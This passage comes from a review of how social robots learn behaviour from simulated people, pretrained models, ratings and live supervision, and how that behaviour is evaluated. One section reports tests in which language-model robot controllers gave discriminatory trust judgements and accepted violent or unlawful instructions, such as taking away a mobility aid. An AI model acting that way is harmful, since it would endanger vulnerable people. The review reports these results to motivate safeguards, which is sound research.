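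Two simulators based on Claude models came close to the real difference, although their simulated people objected far too often, in up to 50% of cases after a challenge. Language models labelled all the reactions and no person checked the labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, simulators vary, so a designer has to compare the chosen one with real people on the reaction the robot will learn from.

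Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to open-ended social interaction. A robot's simulated partner would also need realistic pauses, gaze and movement, which these studies did not measure. If language models struggle to play an impatient customer in writing, it is unwise to assume they can play a child who falls silent at 37.

### Simulation first, people afterwards

Simulation has worked best for moving among pedestrians, where encounters are short, the robot needs to know little beyond positions and speeds, and a collision is an obvious failure. Even there, success usually means arriving without hitting anyone. Gao and colleagues asked people how it felt to be approached, but Wang and colleagues did not ask the people in their trials whether they minded how the robot passed them. None of these studies reports a comparable result for a robot that learned to tutor,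 coach or converse by training only with simulated people.

Defenders of simulation reply that a robot doesn't have to learn everything in simulation. Gao and colleagues wanted their robot to learn a reasonable starting behaviour from simulated people and then refine it with real ones, though they left the second step to future work. For testing, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many systems in simulation, then having people try a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Andriella and colleagues' memory-exercise robot also went from simulation to real people, but only after a therapist had led the sessions that supplied the data for its simulated patients.

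This order can save people a lot of time if the simulator ranks the options roughly right. Song and colleagues needed about 80 encounters for each speaking style, so testing 20 styles with people would take about 1,600. Using a simulator to narrow them down to three would reduce this to 240. But if the simulator wrongly discarded the best style, the trials with people wouldn't reveal the mistake, because nobody would hear that style. Also testing two of the rejected styles with people would raise the total to 400 encounters and give the designer some idea of how far to trust the simulator.

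## Starting from large pretrained language and vision models

Like a simulator, a model trained on what people have written can rule out some bad options before anyone meets the robot. Nobody has thousands of recordings of robots deciding whether to vacuum during a dinner party, but people have written plenty about noise and guests in novels, advice columns and online complaints. A large language model learns from such text and can advise the robot to vacuum later. A vision-language model can apply similar knowledge to camera images. If a robot starts from one of these models, people should only have to teach it what the model gets wrong.

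*InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this head start is. The team, from a robotics company, wrote 210 household scenes for a companion robot and a list of 18 behaviours, such as comforting someone, keeping them company quietly or going off to recharge. A hundred people marked which behaviours were appropriate in a scene, which were inappropriate and which they would choose first. Language models answered the same questions while playing 16 different personalities.

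| How the robot chooses | Matches the person's first choice | The person marked it appropriate | The person marked it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| Whatever people chose most often in other scenes | 15.4% | 40.2% | 44.7% |
| The most common answer from GPT-5.6 Sol's 16 personalities | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |

Without learning anything from these people, the language model made less than a third as many unwanted choices as a robot acting at random. Its 41% agreement with people is also better than it looks, because no robot that treats everyone alike could have exceeded 49.1%, the share of people's answers that matched the most popular first choice in each scene. When the researchers repeated one question, only 43 of 99 people gave the same first choice again, although one repeated question per person can't show whether they were careless or undecided.

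The remaining 11.7% is still about one choice in nine. The researchers included many scenes in which the cues conflict, so the scenes are not a fair sample of home life. The models' answers also varied less than people's, even with the assumed personalities. With equal numbers of answers, people gave an average of 4.7 different first choices per scene, and the models gave between 2.1 and 3.5.

### Choosing an action from a description

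In a method called SayCan, which Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe and test, the language model chooses among actions the robot already knows. Engineers describe each action in words, and software turns the current situation into text. The language model then gives the probability that each action's description is the right continuation of that text. The robot multiplies this by its own estimate of the chance that it can complete the action:

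P(action fits | text) × P(robot completes it | action)

The robot takes the action with the highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text describes a child who stopped at 37 six seconds ago, and the model gives 0.5 to waiting, 0.3 to encouraging her and 0.2 to giving a hint. If the robot can do all three reliably, it waits. It will also wait for every other child who fits the same description, including those who don't know how to continue. The method needs no demonstrations, but the language model can't use information missing from the text. Cloned policies have the same limitation with recordings.

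Xu and colleagues gave their models a written description of each scene, but a robot has to interpret the scene from its camera. *SocialNav-SUB*, a 2025 benchmark, tests vision-language models on real scenes of robots moving among people, and *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that the models it evaluated still had trouble with where people were, how they were moving and what they were doing socially. In one *Social-LLaVA* (2025) example, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro both advised a robot to continue down a narrow passage, where it would have blocked someone's way. Both models are now old, but newer ones still have this difficulty.

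*RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 2,035 images of places where robots might work. The models had to judge whether an action would be proper or where the robot should stand or move. One example of bad manners is fetching water in somebody else's glass. The researchers removed behaviours that a model could judge without looking at the image. The models did worse than people, and giving them extra social knowledge consistently helped. All but 223 of the images are synthetic, so the models may score differently on images from a robot's own camera.

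### Judging behaviour in place of people

A language model can also replace the human rater. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had ten copies of GPT-4o each write a short program that scores a whole robot movement. For an arm that feeds people with a spoon, one program awarded up to 30 points for getting close to the mouth, 25 for not pressing on the person, 20 for smoothness and 15 for holding the spoon steady. The programs each score two movements, and software combines their scores into a single preference, which trains a reward model as a person's choice would. The benchmark tasks needed between 600 and 5,000 comparisons each, far more than most volunteers would be willing to make, but the programs can make them with very little computation.

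The combination rule accounts for how far apart each program scores the two movements. Each program's weight is split between the first movement, the second and "undecided", and the undecided share grows as the scores get closer. A program that scores two movements 9 to 1 can therefore outweigh two programs that score the other movement higher by 51 to 49, whereas a majority vote would go with the two. In a simulated button-pressing task, the robot's success rate at the end of training was 38% with one copy of the model judging, 75% with ten and 64% with twenty. Adding copies doesn't help with mistakes they all make, and the rule treats their agreement as independent evidence even though they share the same training.

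*PrefCLM* does not report how often these preferences agreed with people's. The closest evidence is from an optional filter that compares each program's choices with an expert's on 15 pairs of movements. On the benchmark tasks, programs passed if their similarity to the expert exceeded 0.5 or 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Passing is weak evidence of agreement. The paper codes a preference for the first movement as 0 and for the second as 1, so a program that guessed at random would average a similarity of about 0.5 if the expert's choices were evenly split.

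The researchers also tried the feeding arm on ten university staff and students. Each person said how they wanted to be fed and commented after three rounds of training, and the language models rewrote their programs to match. People were more satisfied with this arm than with one that had received no comments or one tuned by a single language model. No version learned from people's comparisons, so the study can't show whether the language models judged as well as the people they replaced. The programs could use only measurements such as the spoon's position, the force on the person and the angle of the head, none of which shows whether the person has finished chewing.

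Language models look less capable when their judgements are compared directly with people's. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) described 3,000 simulated home scenes to several language models and asked them to rate how appropriate nine robot actions would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores from the best model, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.34 with people's. A small neural network trained only on people's ratings, using the same scene features, reached 0.42. GPT-4o is now an old model, and people disagreed about many of the scenes. Still, robot designers who had a few thousand ratings would have done better to train a model on them than to ask GPT-4o.

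### Refining a robot's gestures over five rounds

A pretrained model can instead provide a first attempt that people then improve. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to write the code for a Pepper humanoid's gestures. For each sentence Pepper speaks, the model combines commands from a library the researchers supplied into a gesture. Each command moves one joint to a given angle at a given speed and then waits.

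The team used 50 everyday phrases, ten each for greeting, encouragement, apology, explanation and collaboration. In each of five rounds, 50 new people recruited online each watched 20 short videos and rated every gesture from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. That gave 1,000 evaluations per round, or 20 per gesture. Pepper's words stayed the same throughout, but its gestures changed after each of the first four rounds.

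The ratings reached the model in two ways. The researchers put the average scores and a summary of people's comments into the model's instructions, next to the code for the gesture. They also retrained the model on pairs of gestures, using a method called *direct preference optimisation*. It builds on the preference formula for comparisons but adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. For a preferred gesture g and a rejected gesture h, training minimises

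−log σ(β[log(π(g)/π₀(g)) − log(π(h)/π₀(h))])

π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a gesture's code, π₀ is that probability before this training, β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The loss falls as g becomes more probable relative to h.

Ratings were significantly higher in the fifth round than in the first for all three qualities and all five kinds of phrase. The average relevance of encouraging gestures rose from 2.00 to 2.78. Expressiveness improved less, and its largest gain was 0.32 points, for apologies. Roughly half of the fifth-round ratings were above 3, so the gestures went from poor to middling. Scores rose most after the first round of feedback, then lost some of that gain before recovering.

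The feedback had side effects. When people complained about Pepper's arm movements, the model almost stopped using the arms, and in the third round it mostly nodded. By the fourth, it had started bending forward to apologise, which people liked. By the fifth, its gestures had become less varied. Without the earlier feedback in its instructions, the retrained model used the same four or five gestures for everything. This may be partly because the researchers mostly compared gestures for different phrases of the same kind. If a bow for one apology is rated above a nod for another, the training encourages bowing for both.

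Most of the improvement came from putting feedback in the instructions, while retraining mainly helped with relevance and fluidity. This is encouraging for teachers who can't retrain a model but can write comments. But every round tested phrases that people had already commented on, so we don't know whether the gestures would improve for a new sentence. The study also didn't compare the gestures with a professional animator's, and nobody met the robot in person.

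### Knowing where to look, but not when

People who watched Pepper repeatedly mentioned that its gestures didn't match its speech. This was partly because the robot's speech software made it hard to align the two. But text is also a poor source of information about timing. A writer on manners can advise readers to nod while listening without specifying that the nod should come a fraction of a second after a particular word.

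One solution is to use a pretrained model to choose what the robot does, and a separate model trained on recordings of people to produce the movement. *Eye, Robot* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this for the gaze of a humanoid head. A vision-language model receives a camera image and an instruction such as "Notice the man in the white shirt", and picks out the target. A faster program tracks the target, and a third model, trained on webcam recordings of people, coordinates the neck, eyes and eyelids. This third model can update 60 times a second, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the slower vision-language model.

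In a test on 1,848 two-second clips, the learned movement was typically within about 0.8 degrees of the person's at each joint. A simple learned alternative was off by about 1 degree, and a written rule that moved the eyes before the head was off by nearly 8. Every method received the person's true eye movements as input, which made the test easier because these accounted for four of the seven scored joints. The main model had learned from one person and copied five others less well until the researchers adjusted it for each of them, which cut the typical error from about 2.4 degrees to 1.1.

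Hu and colleagues did not measure how often the vision-language model chose the right target, or ask anyone whether the gaze looked natural. They also note that their system has no policy for when to shift its gaze, for instance to hand over a turn in conversation. It learned from the recordings how to move its eyes and head once it had a target. To learn when to look away, it would need recordings of conversations or feedback from the person it was looking at.

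### Prejudice and harmful instructions

The text from which a model learns not to interrupt guests' conversations also contains prejudice. Azeem and colleagues tested models for this prejudice by putting descriptions of people into typical robot tasks. For example, they told a model that it was a manufacturing robot and had to place low, medium or high trust in people, then described a person and compared the probabilities of the three answers. Other tasks covered how close to stand, whom to rescue first and what facial expression to show. The descriptions varied by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

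The models' answers were consistent with direct discrimination. For example, they labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". Every model failed separate tests with free-form requests, in which models accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, including taking away someone's mobility aid.

Azeem and colleagues deliberately included personal details such as religion in the prompt to find out what would happen if designers allowed them. A robot may not need to know anyone's religion to keep a polite distance, but the researchers argue that it may also pick up such details in conversation or from its camera. A model that approves an instruction in a test hasn't carried it out, but a robot that turns the model's answers into movement needs some other safeguard before it acts on them.

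The tests date from 2024, so their results don't show how often current models fail. Developers have to repeat the tests whenever they change the model. Restricting the robot's actions offers more lasting protection against the worst instructions. Andriella and colleagues' memory-exercise robot had only seven approved levels of help, so no request could have made it take a patient's walking frame.

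A list of approved actions offers much less protection against discrimination. Standing close and standing far away may both be acceptable, and a teacher who approves each choice on a tablet would see nothing wrong with either. The problem appears only if the robot regularly keeps farther from one group than another. To find it, somebody has to compare the robot's behaviour across many people, or change only the description of the person and check whether the robot's choice changes.

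### What people still have to teach

Supporters of pretrained models can reply that few robots need to rely on them for everything. Song and colleagues' shopping-mall robot, for example, used a language model only to decide what to say. Lee and colleagues used a language model to write gestures, but it couldn't judge them, so people's ratings were used to correct the gestures. To test how much such feedback adds, Doğan and colleagues trained a network to correct a language model's appropriateness scores, first using only people's ratings and then also their reasons, such as that the robot was too close or the room too crowded.

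| Correlation with people's ratings | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own scores | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| After correction without reasons | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| After correction with reasons | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The first row covers all the scenes, and the other two cover only those with usable reasons. When the system had people's reasons, the choice of starting language model made almost no difference. This supports keeping human feedback, but it also raises doubts about how much the pretrained model contributed. The comparison favours the reasons because they came from the people whose ratings the system had to predict, and someone who says that the robot is dangerously close has nearly given the rating already.

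Language models were much better at sorting those reasons than at predicting the ratings. A small version of GPT-4o sorted people's written explanations into categories and matched a researcher's labels 95% of the time on a sample of 200. Shibata and colleagues similarly used a vision-language model to label who touched whom in recordings. In both cases, people supplied the behaviour or the judgement and the pretrained model only described it, which seems a safer use of the model than having it decide what is polite.

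A robot can't ask for reasons before every action, so Doğan and colleagues wanted theirs to ask only when people would probably disagree. The best programs predicted disagreement with about 56% accuracy on the larger of two datasets, where guessing would give 50%, and 64% on the smaller one, which had more ratings per scene. Eleven people making the same prediction on the larger dataset were right 45% of the time. A robot relying on these predictions would often ask when it didn't need to and act without asking when it should have asked.

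## Who decides what good social behaviour is, and how it is measured

A robot that always knew when to ask for help would still need to know whose judgement to follow. When a child stops at 37, she may want the robot to tell her the answer, her teacher may want it to wait, and a researcher may care only about her score next month. Whoever tests the robot also has no reward function, because a formula that reliably scored good social behaviour could have been used to train the robot.

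Developers tend to judge a robot by a standard that follows from how they taught it. If it learned from an expert's examples, they check how closely its behaviour matches the expert's. If it learned from ratings or smiles, they look for approval, ideally from the end user. If they wrote a reward or built a simulator, they usually measure an outcome, such as arriving without a collision. For a tutoring or therapy robot, the outcome that matters is whether the person learns or recovers.

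### Approval, resemblance and results

A robot can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In the school study by Senft and colleagues, the autonomous robot matched its teacher's timing but did not raise the children's test scores more than a passive robot did. Senft's doctoral thesis, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (2018), reports game measures 10% to 30% better than with the passive robot, so a developer who measured only the game would have reported a success.

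Motivation is an equally unreliable sign of learning. *Scaffolding the human partner by contrastive guidance in an explanatory human-robot dialogue* cites one study in which a robot's supportive behaviour increased both motivation and learning of an artificial language, and another in which a strategy for motivating children did not help them learn.

Measuring a robot by its resemblance to an expert has a different weakness in that it assumes the expert is skilled. People could barely tell Christen and colleagues' model from its operator, but that doesn't show that the operator was good company. As *LEADOR* acknowledges, the researchers designed the school study without teachers, so it can't show whether a teacher would have wanted the same behaviour.

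It makes more sense to use each standard for what it can measure. Runners can say whether they want to run 5 kilometres and whether they can stand the coach, but they are less able to say which remark in week three kept them going. An instructor can judge that remark when the robot makes it, long before the result can be measured, but only the result can show whether the instructor was right. Cases are difficult when someone has to overrule the user's approval for the sake of the result.

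### When a coach may push

For the doctoral thesis *Expert-Informed Design and Automation of Persuasive, Socially Assistive Robots*, Winkle (2020) used five focus groups and eight interviews to ask 21 therapists how they get patients to do exercises on their own between appointments. Most of the therapists' methods depended on their relationship with the patient. Winkle concludes that a robot meant to help in this way must also be able to influence people, and acknowledges that this raises ethical questions.

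One therapist described two patients, P and A. P expected direct, businesslike therapy and would have been disappointed with anything else. A needed constant support, so the therapist joked with her, turned to the serious part and then went back to joking. When Winkle asked whether this was a bit of coercion, the therapist agreed, but said that A knew he would pester her and didn't mind because the rest of the visit was fun.

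A robot rewarded for A's approval might keep the jokes and drop the pestering. If it were rewarded for completed exercises, it might learn to make her feel guilty if guilt led her to exercise more. A therapist in the study also worried about patients who exercise to please their therapist, when they should be doing it for themselves. Such a patient would score well on both approval and exercise, but might stop exercising as soon as the visits ended.

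The therapist's treatment of A seems legitimate because the exercises were for her own recovery, she knew what he was doing, and he depended on her letting him into the room. A shop's robot that used the same banter to sell her something would serve the shop's goal instead of hers. A robot that acted hurt when she skipped a session would rely on her believing it had feelings. Children and people with dementia may not be able to judge a robot's methods, so a parent or clinician has to agree to the goal. That is a reason to allow the robot less pressure, because the person under pressure didn't choose the goal.

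Developers can measure some aspects of good social behaviour. In one of Winkle's experiments, people did wrist exercises with a persuasive robot. She counted their repetitions and asked whether the robot seemed genuine, whether it was deceptive and whether its behaviour was acceptable. The count alone would not show whether the robot had persuaded people with an honest compliment or a lie.

It is also unclear whether a robot would influence patients itself or rely on the therapist's influence. Patients may do their exercises because they know the therapist will ask about them, and the therapists disagreed about whether a watching robot would have the same effect. Winkle suggests comparing a robot that shares its data with the therapist with one that doesn't. If patients exercise more only when the robot shares its data, they are responding to the therapist's supervision, and the clinic should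 be open with them about that.

The interviews also give a reason to doubt that experts share a single standard. No two focus groups ranked the influences on patients' engagement in the same order, and one group decided it was impossible to rank them. Seven of the eight interviewees struggled with sorting patients into fixed types. Two good therapists might push the same patient in different ways, in which case a robot that copied one would look wrong to the other.

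### How many children it takes to detect a small gain

Approval and resemblance can both mislead, but experiments with robots are usually too small to judge behaviour by its results instead. In the school study, the average learning gain, as a fraction of the possible improvement, was 0.12 with the passive robot and 0.14 with the autonomous one. Each group had 25 children, and each average had a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 either way.

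The width of the interval reveals how much the children varied. For 25 children, a 95% interval extends about 2.06 standard errors either way, so the standard error was about 0.05/2.06 = 0.024. Multiplying by √25 gives a standard deviation of about 0.12. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many children in each group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.12²/δ²

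For δ = 0.02, the difference in the school study, n is about 560 children per group, more than 20 times as many as Senft and colleagues had. With 25 per group, they could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.095, which is nearly as large as the passive group's gain.

The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about −0.05 to 0.09, so the autonomous robot might have cut the children's average gain by two-fifths or raised it by three-quarters. The study's Bayes factor favoured no difference, but it is weak evidence against a small effect because it compared no difference with a range of possible effects, many of them large.

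A difference of 0.02 may not be worth detecting, since a child who starts with half the answers right would finish on 57% instead of 56%. Researchers would do better to ask a school in advance what improvement would justify buying a robot. If the answer is 0.06, which would take the same child to 59%, they need about 63 children per group, a ninth as many as they would need to detect a difference of 0.02.

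### Judging a new policy from old recordings

Recruiting hundreds of children for every new version of a robot is expensive, so developers want to reuse old sessions. They can do this by *reweighting*, also called importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tutor recorded 100 pauses. It gave a hint in 20 of them, and 12 of those children solved the problem. It stayed silent in the other 80, and 32 children solved it. The success rate was 44%. A new policy would give hints 40% of the time instead of 20%, so each recorded hint gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each silence gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The estimated success rate for the new policy is

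(2 × 12 + 0.75 × 32)/100 = 48%

and no child had to meet the new robot. This works because the recordings contain plenty of both actions and each pause has its own result.

In a tutoring session with one test at the end, the result depends on every decision. The weight of the whole session is then the product of the ratios at each step:

w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁)/π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_new(a₂ | s₂)/π_old(a₂ | s₂)] × …

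If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of a session's 20 steps, the session's weight is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. That child's test score would count about a million times as much as the score from a session with a weight of 1.

For example, suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, while the new one always picks the action it rates highest. A recorded session gets a weight of about a million if it matches the new policy's choices at all 20 steps, and zero otherwise. Only about one session in a million will match throughout, so with 25 recordings the estimate will almost certainly be zero, however good the new policy is. The method is right on average over endless sets of recordings, which doesn't help a developer who has only one set.

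At the school robot's rate of about eight suggestions a minute, 20 decisions take two and a half minutes. Policies that differ less can be compared over longer periods, but not indefinitely, because even a ratio of 1.1 at every decision gives a weight of about 7 after 20 decisions and about 93,000 after 120.

Developers can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the old policy. They can also judge each decision by what happens immediately afterwards, but this ignores later effects. Neither solution helps with actions that the old policy never took. Recordings of a human teacher add another problem, because they don't include the probability of each choice she made. If she gave hints only to children who looked lost, and the robot can't detect that look, hints will seem less effective than they are. Reweighting is useful for checking small changes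 to short decisions, such as when to offer a greeting, but it can't replace a trial of a new tutor.

### Scoring robots that move among people

Researchers in social navigation have done the most to agree on measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) grew out of a 2022 symposium and appeared in a journal in February 2025. It defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves.

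"Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms" divides good social behaviour into eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (making its intentions clear), politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative and suiting the context. Context determines how much each of the others counts. A hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering post, so no fixed set of weights would suit both robots, even in the same corridor.

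Francis and colleagues treat people's own reports as the best measure of social behaviour, but surveys are expensive and easy to do badly. Their guidelines therefore recommend using computed measures, such as collisions and distance from people, to filter out bad policies in simulation. Once the robot is reliable, people should rate it using questions that researchers have tested for consistency and bias. Francis and colleagues also ask for full distributions, not just averages, because a robot that passes 99 people at 1.2 metres and runs into the hundredth still has an average distance of 1.19 metres.

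Another option is a program trained to predict people's ratings. Francis and colleagues judged that existing programs were not ready to serve as a general standard. Such a program is a reward model, so it has the same weaknesses as other reward models.

Recent studies follow the guidelines' list of measures but define them differently. *SONG* (2026), a simulated benchmark, requires a robot to stay at least 0.5 metres from people to respect their personal space, while *SoGuDiff* (2026) counts anything within about 1.2 metres as an intrusion. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second passes 0.8 metres from a person who is standing still. It intrudes for about 1.8 seconds under the *SoGuDiff* definition but not at all under the *SONG* one. Francis and colleagues ask researchers to report such settings, without which the scores are hard to interpret.

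Papers can use the same name for opposite measures. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), "space compliance" is the share of time the robot stays more than half a metre from people, so a high score is good. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026), it is the share of time the robot spends inside a personal zone, so a high score means more intrusion.

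The study of proxemics-based rewards also calculates its social scores only from runs in which the robot reached its goal. It excludes failed runs because they are often short and end abruptly, which distorts the averages. But this can make a robot that fails in crowds look better than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 scenes are easy and cause no intrusion, while 20 are crowded and any robot that gets through spends half its time too close to someone. A robot that completes all 100 has an average intrusion of 10%. One that crashes in every crowded scene has an average of zero. Readers can see the problem only if they also check the collision rate, which the study reports.

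Some newer measures come closer to what people mean by manners. *SoGuDiff* records how often a robot cuts across someone's path, how often it gets between two people walking together, and on which side it passes. These measures are separate from the social cost that the robot learned to imitate, so the robot isn't simply scored on the formula it trained with. However, the simulated pedestrians don't respond to the robot, so the scores don't reflect whether anyone had to step aside. *RESONATE* (2026), a test for real service robots, includes a measure of how much the robot and people push each other off course. This measure uses the social force model, so it is only as good as that model's account of people. *RESONATE* also uses qualitative measures, but still calls the choice of measures an open problem.

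### Waiting when someone stops

*Beyond Isolation* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark, shows how a single measure can reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers had human operators steer simulated robots through 1,779 routes in homes, shops and offices, then gave four navigation models tasks of the same kind, including following a person. When that person paused, a good robot would wait. The researchers sorted what happened during these pauses into four outcomes.

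| | Waited correctly | Gave up following | Came too close | Overshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 81.8% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
| OmniNav | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Uni-NaVid | 29.4% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 5.9% |
| MTU3D | 25.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| PoliFormer | 13.3% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% |

OmniNav and PoliFormer scored better than the human operator on intrusion alone because they stopped following the person they were supposed to follow. PoliFormer stopped most often and spent the smallest share of its time within 1.2 metres of people, but it followed properly less than 10% of the time. Scoring waiting and intrusion together reveals this failure and improves on counting collisions.

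The percentages are consistent with very small samples, perhaps 8 pauses each for OmniNav and MTU3D and 44 for the operator, so the order of the models means little. The gap between the operator and the models is large enough to take seriously, but the operator is the standard here, and this operator came too close in about one pause in six. The simulated people walked along set paths at about 1 metre per second and could not judge the robot's behaviour.

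### After the novelty wears off

People's opinions of a robot change as they become familiar with it, so results from a first meeting may not last. Researchers call this the *novelty effect*. Francis and colleagues note that when people adjust to a robot, measures such as time and efficiency can also improve immediately, even if the robot has learned nothing. In one study they cite, a robot that first demonstrated how it signalled its intentions had far fewer conflicts with people in a hallway.

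Testing a robot only around people who are used to it can hide a dangerous fault. Participants at the symposium described robots that had avoided collisions around their development teams for a long time and then ran into visitors. The teams had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. Some participants also reported that newcomers tolerated the fewest mistakes, robot researchers tolerated more, and the staff who looked after the robots every day tolerated the most. A robot's approval rating can therefore rise because its raters have got used to it.

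Separating these effects requires long studies, which are rare. One is the 11-week study of the running coach. Winkle's thesis reports 151 sessions under the instructor and 32 with the robot alone, counting all ten people who joined, and concludes that the robot helped keep people motivated. But every runner had a robot, so the study can't show how many would have kept going without one.

Scassellati and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Social Skills in Children with ASD Using a Long-Term, In-Home Social Robot*, put an autonomous robot in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month. Each child spent half an hour a day with the robot and a caregiver, doing activities such as storytelling and seeing things from another person's point of view. The children stayed engaged throughout. They also got better at joint attention (sharing a focus of interest with someone else) with adults when the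 robot was absent.

An improvement that appears when the robot is absent is much better evidence than smiles during a session. But no comparison group did the same activities without a robot, and half an hour a day with an attentive caregiver might have helped by itself. Francis and colleagues also expect people to behave differently at their hundredth encounter with a robot than at their tenth. A month of daily sessions is only about 30 encounters, and neither of these studies reached a hundred.

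### Several teachers and a random robot

The most useful next experiment would compare robots that different experts had taught the same task. The school study's food-web game would suit this, because teaching a robot to help with it takes only a few hours. Six schoolteachers could each teach their own robot. A seventh robot would follow rules that the teachers wrote together, and an eighth would choose at random from the same actions. The random robot would have to act as often as the taught ones and use the same mix of actions, so that any difference came from when the robots acted rather than how much they helped.

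Children would take one test straight after the game and another six weeks later, both marked by someone who didn't know which robot they had played with. The experiment would need about 500 children, based on the earlier figure of 63 for each of the eight robots to detect a difference of 0.06, or 630 if one in five missed the later test. These totals assume that scores on the later test would vary as much as those in the original study. The researchers would have to choose a few comparisons in advance, because eight robots make 28 possible pairs and one or two would seem to differ by chance.

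The teachers could also rate recordings of all eight robots without knowing which was theirs, and the children could say whether they wanted to play again. The researchers could then apply all three standards to the same behaviour. If the taught robots did no better than the random one after six weeks, learning the teachers' timing would not be worth the effort for this game. If they did better than the random robot but not the one with written rules, an engineer could save the teachers' time by writing the rules instead. If the six taught robots differed widely, schools would have to care more about who taught a robot than about which algorithm it used.

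## How much a robot may learn on live people

Before six teachers could compare their robots on 500 children, each would have to train one on other children. The school study needed 25 children to train its one robot, so six robots would need about 150. These children would play with robots that hadn't yet learned when to give a hint, and only a teacher with a tablet would protect them from the robots' mistakes.

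Researchers who favour live learning doubt that the robot can learn the job any other way, given the gaps in recordings and simulators. Those who want learning finished beforehand object that the first child gets the worst robot, while later children benefit from what it learned.

This objection is stronger in some settings than in others. The runners in Winkle and colleagues' study trained with the same robot for weeks, so each of them could benefit from what it learned about them. A visitor who stops once at a shopping-mall robot gets no such benefit, and may not know that the robot is learning.

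A robot that learns on live people can injure or distress them, lose their trust, or compromise their privacy. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety. Physical harm is the easiest to detect, since a sensor can register a collision. Distress can go unnoticed. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual workshop, the ratings people gave when prompted had almost no relation to how safe they had felt.

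When users lose trust in a robot and stop using it, its average rating can rise. Suppose 70 of a robot's 100 regular users rate it 6 out of 7 and the other 30 rate it 2, for an average of 4.8. If the 30 stop coming, the average rises to 6 although the robot hasn't improved. A robot that learns from these ratings will reinforce whatever it did the week they left.

### What has gone wrong so far

There appears to be no public record of a social robot injuring someone because of what it learned from people. Robots that weren't learning have hurt people in public places. In 2016, a security robot made by Knightscope knocked down a toddler in a Californian shopping centre and, according to his parents, ran over his foot. Knightscope said the boy had run into the robot's path.

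The clearest documented harm from collecting training data is to privacy. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that pictures taken by iRobot's test vacuum cleaners, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up in online groups. Contract workers who labelled the pictures, several companies removed from iRobot, had posted them. iRobot said that the people in the test homes had agreed in writing to send it video, but their consent didn't keep the pictures private.

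The lack of recorded injuries is only weak evidence that robots can learn safely among people, because few social robots learn this way and researchers usually stand nearby when they do. Nobody has to report harms such as a robot making a child feel stupid.

### A supervisor's attention

An expert who can cancel each action before it happens seems to offer the best protection, provided she is paying attention, because she can recognise a tactless hint as well as a dangerous movement. SPARC carries out any suggested action that the teacher doesn't cancel. If it makes eight suggestions a minute and she spends 15 seconds helping another child, two actions go ahead without her seeing them.

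In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied how people's attention changes when a machine is usually right. Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that flagged most events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without one responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two times in three.

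People watch an automated system less closely when its reliability is constant. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. Participants detected 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant.

A drop in the share of mistakes the teacher catches can cancel out a robot's progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained robot tutor makes ten bad suggestions per session and the teacher catches 97% of them, so the child gets 0.3 bad actions on average. After training, the robot makes only two bad suggestions, but the teacher catches just 59%, so the child is worse off, with an average of about 0.8 bad actions.

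In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the street with her bicycle. The employee who was supposed to take over had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the employee's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against operators becoming complacent.

The school study doesn't fit this pattern, because the teacher cancelled suggestions she knew were good. But she supervised for only about three hours, and the robot wasn't reliable enough to make her complacent. That danger is greater for someone who has supervised a reliable robot every afternoon for a year.

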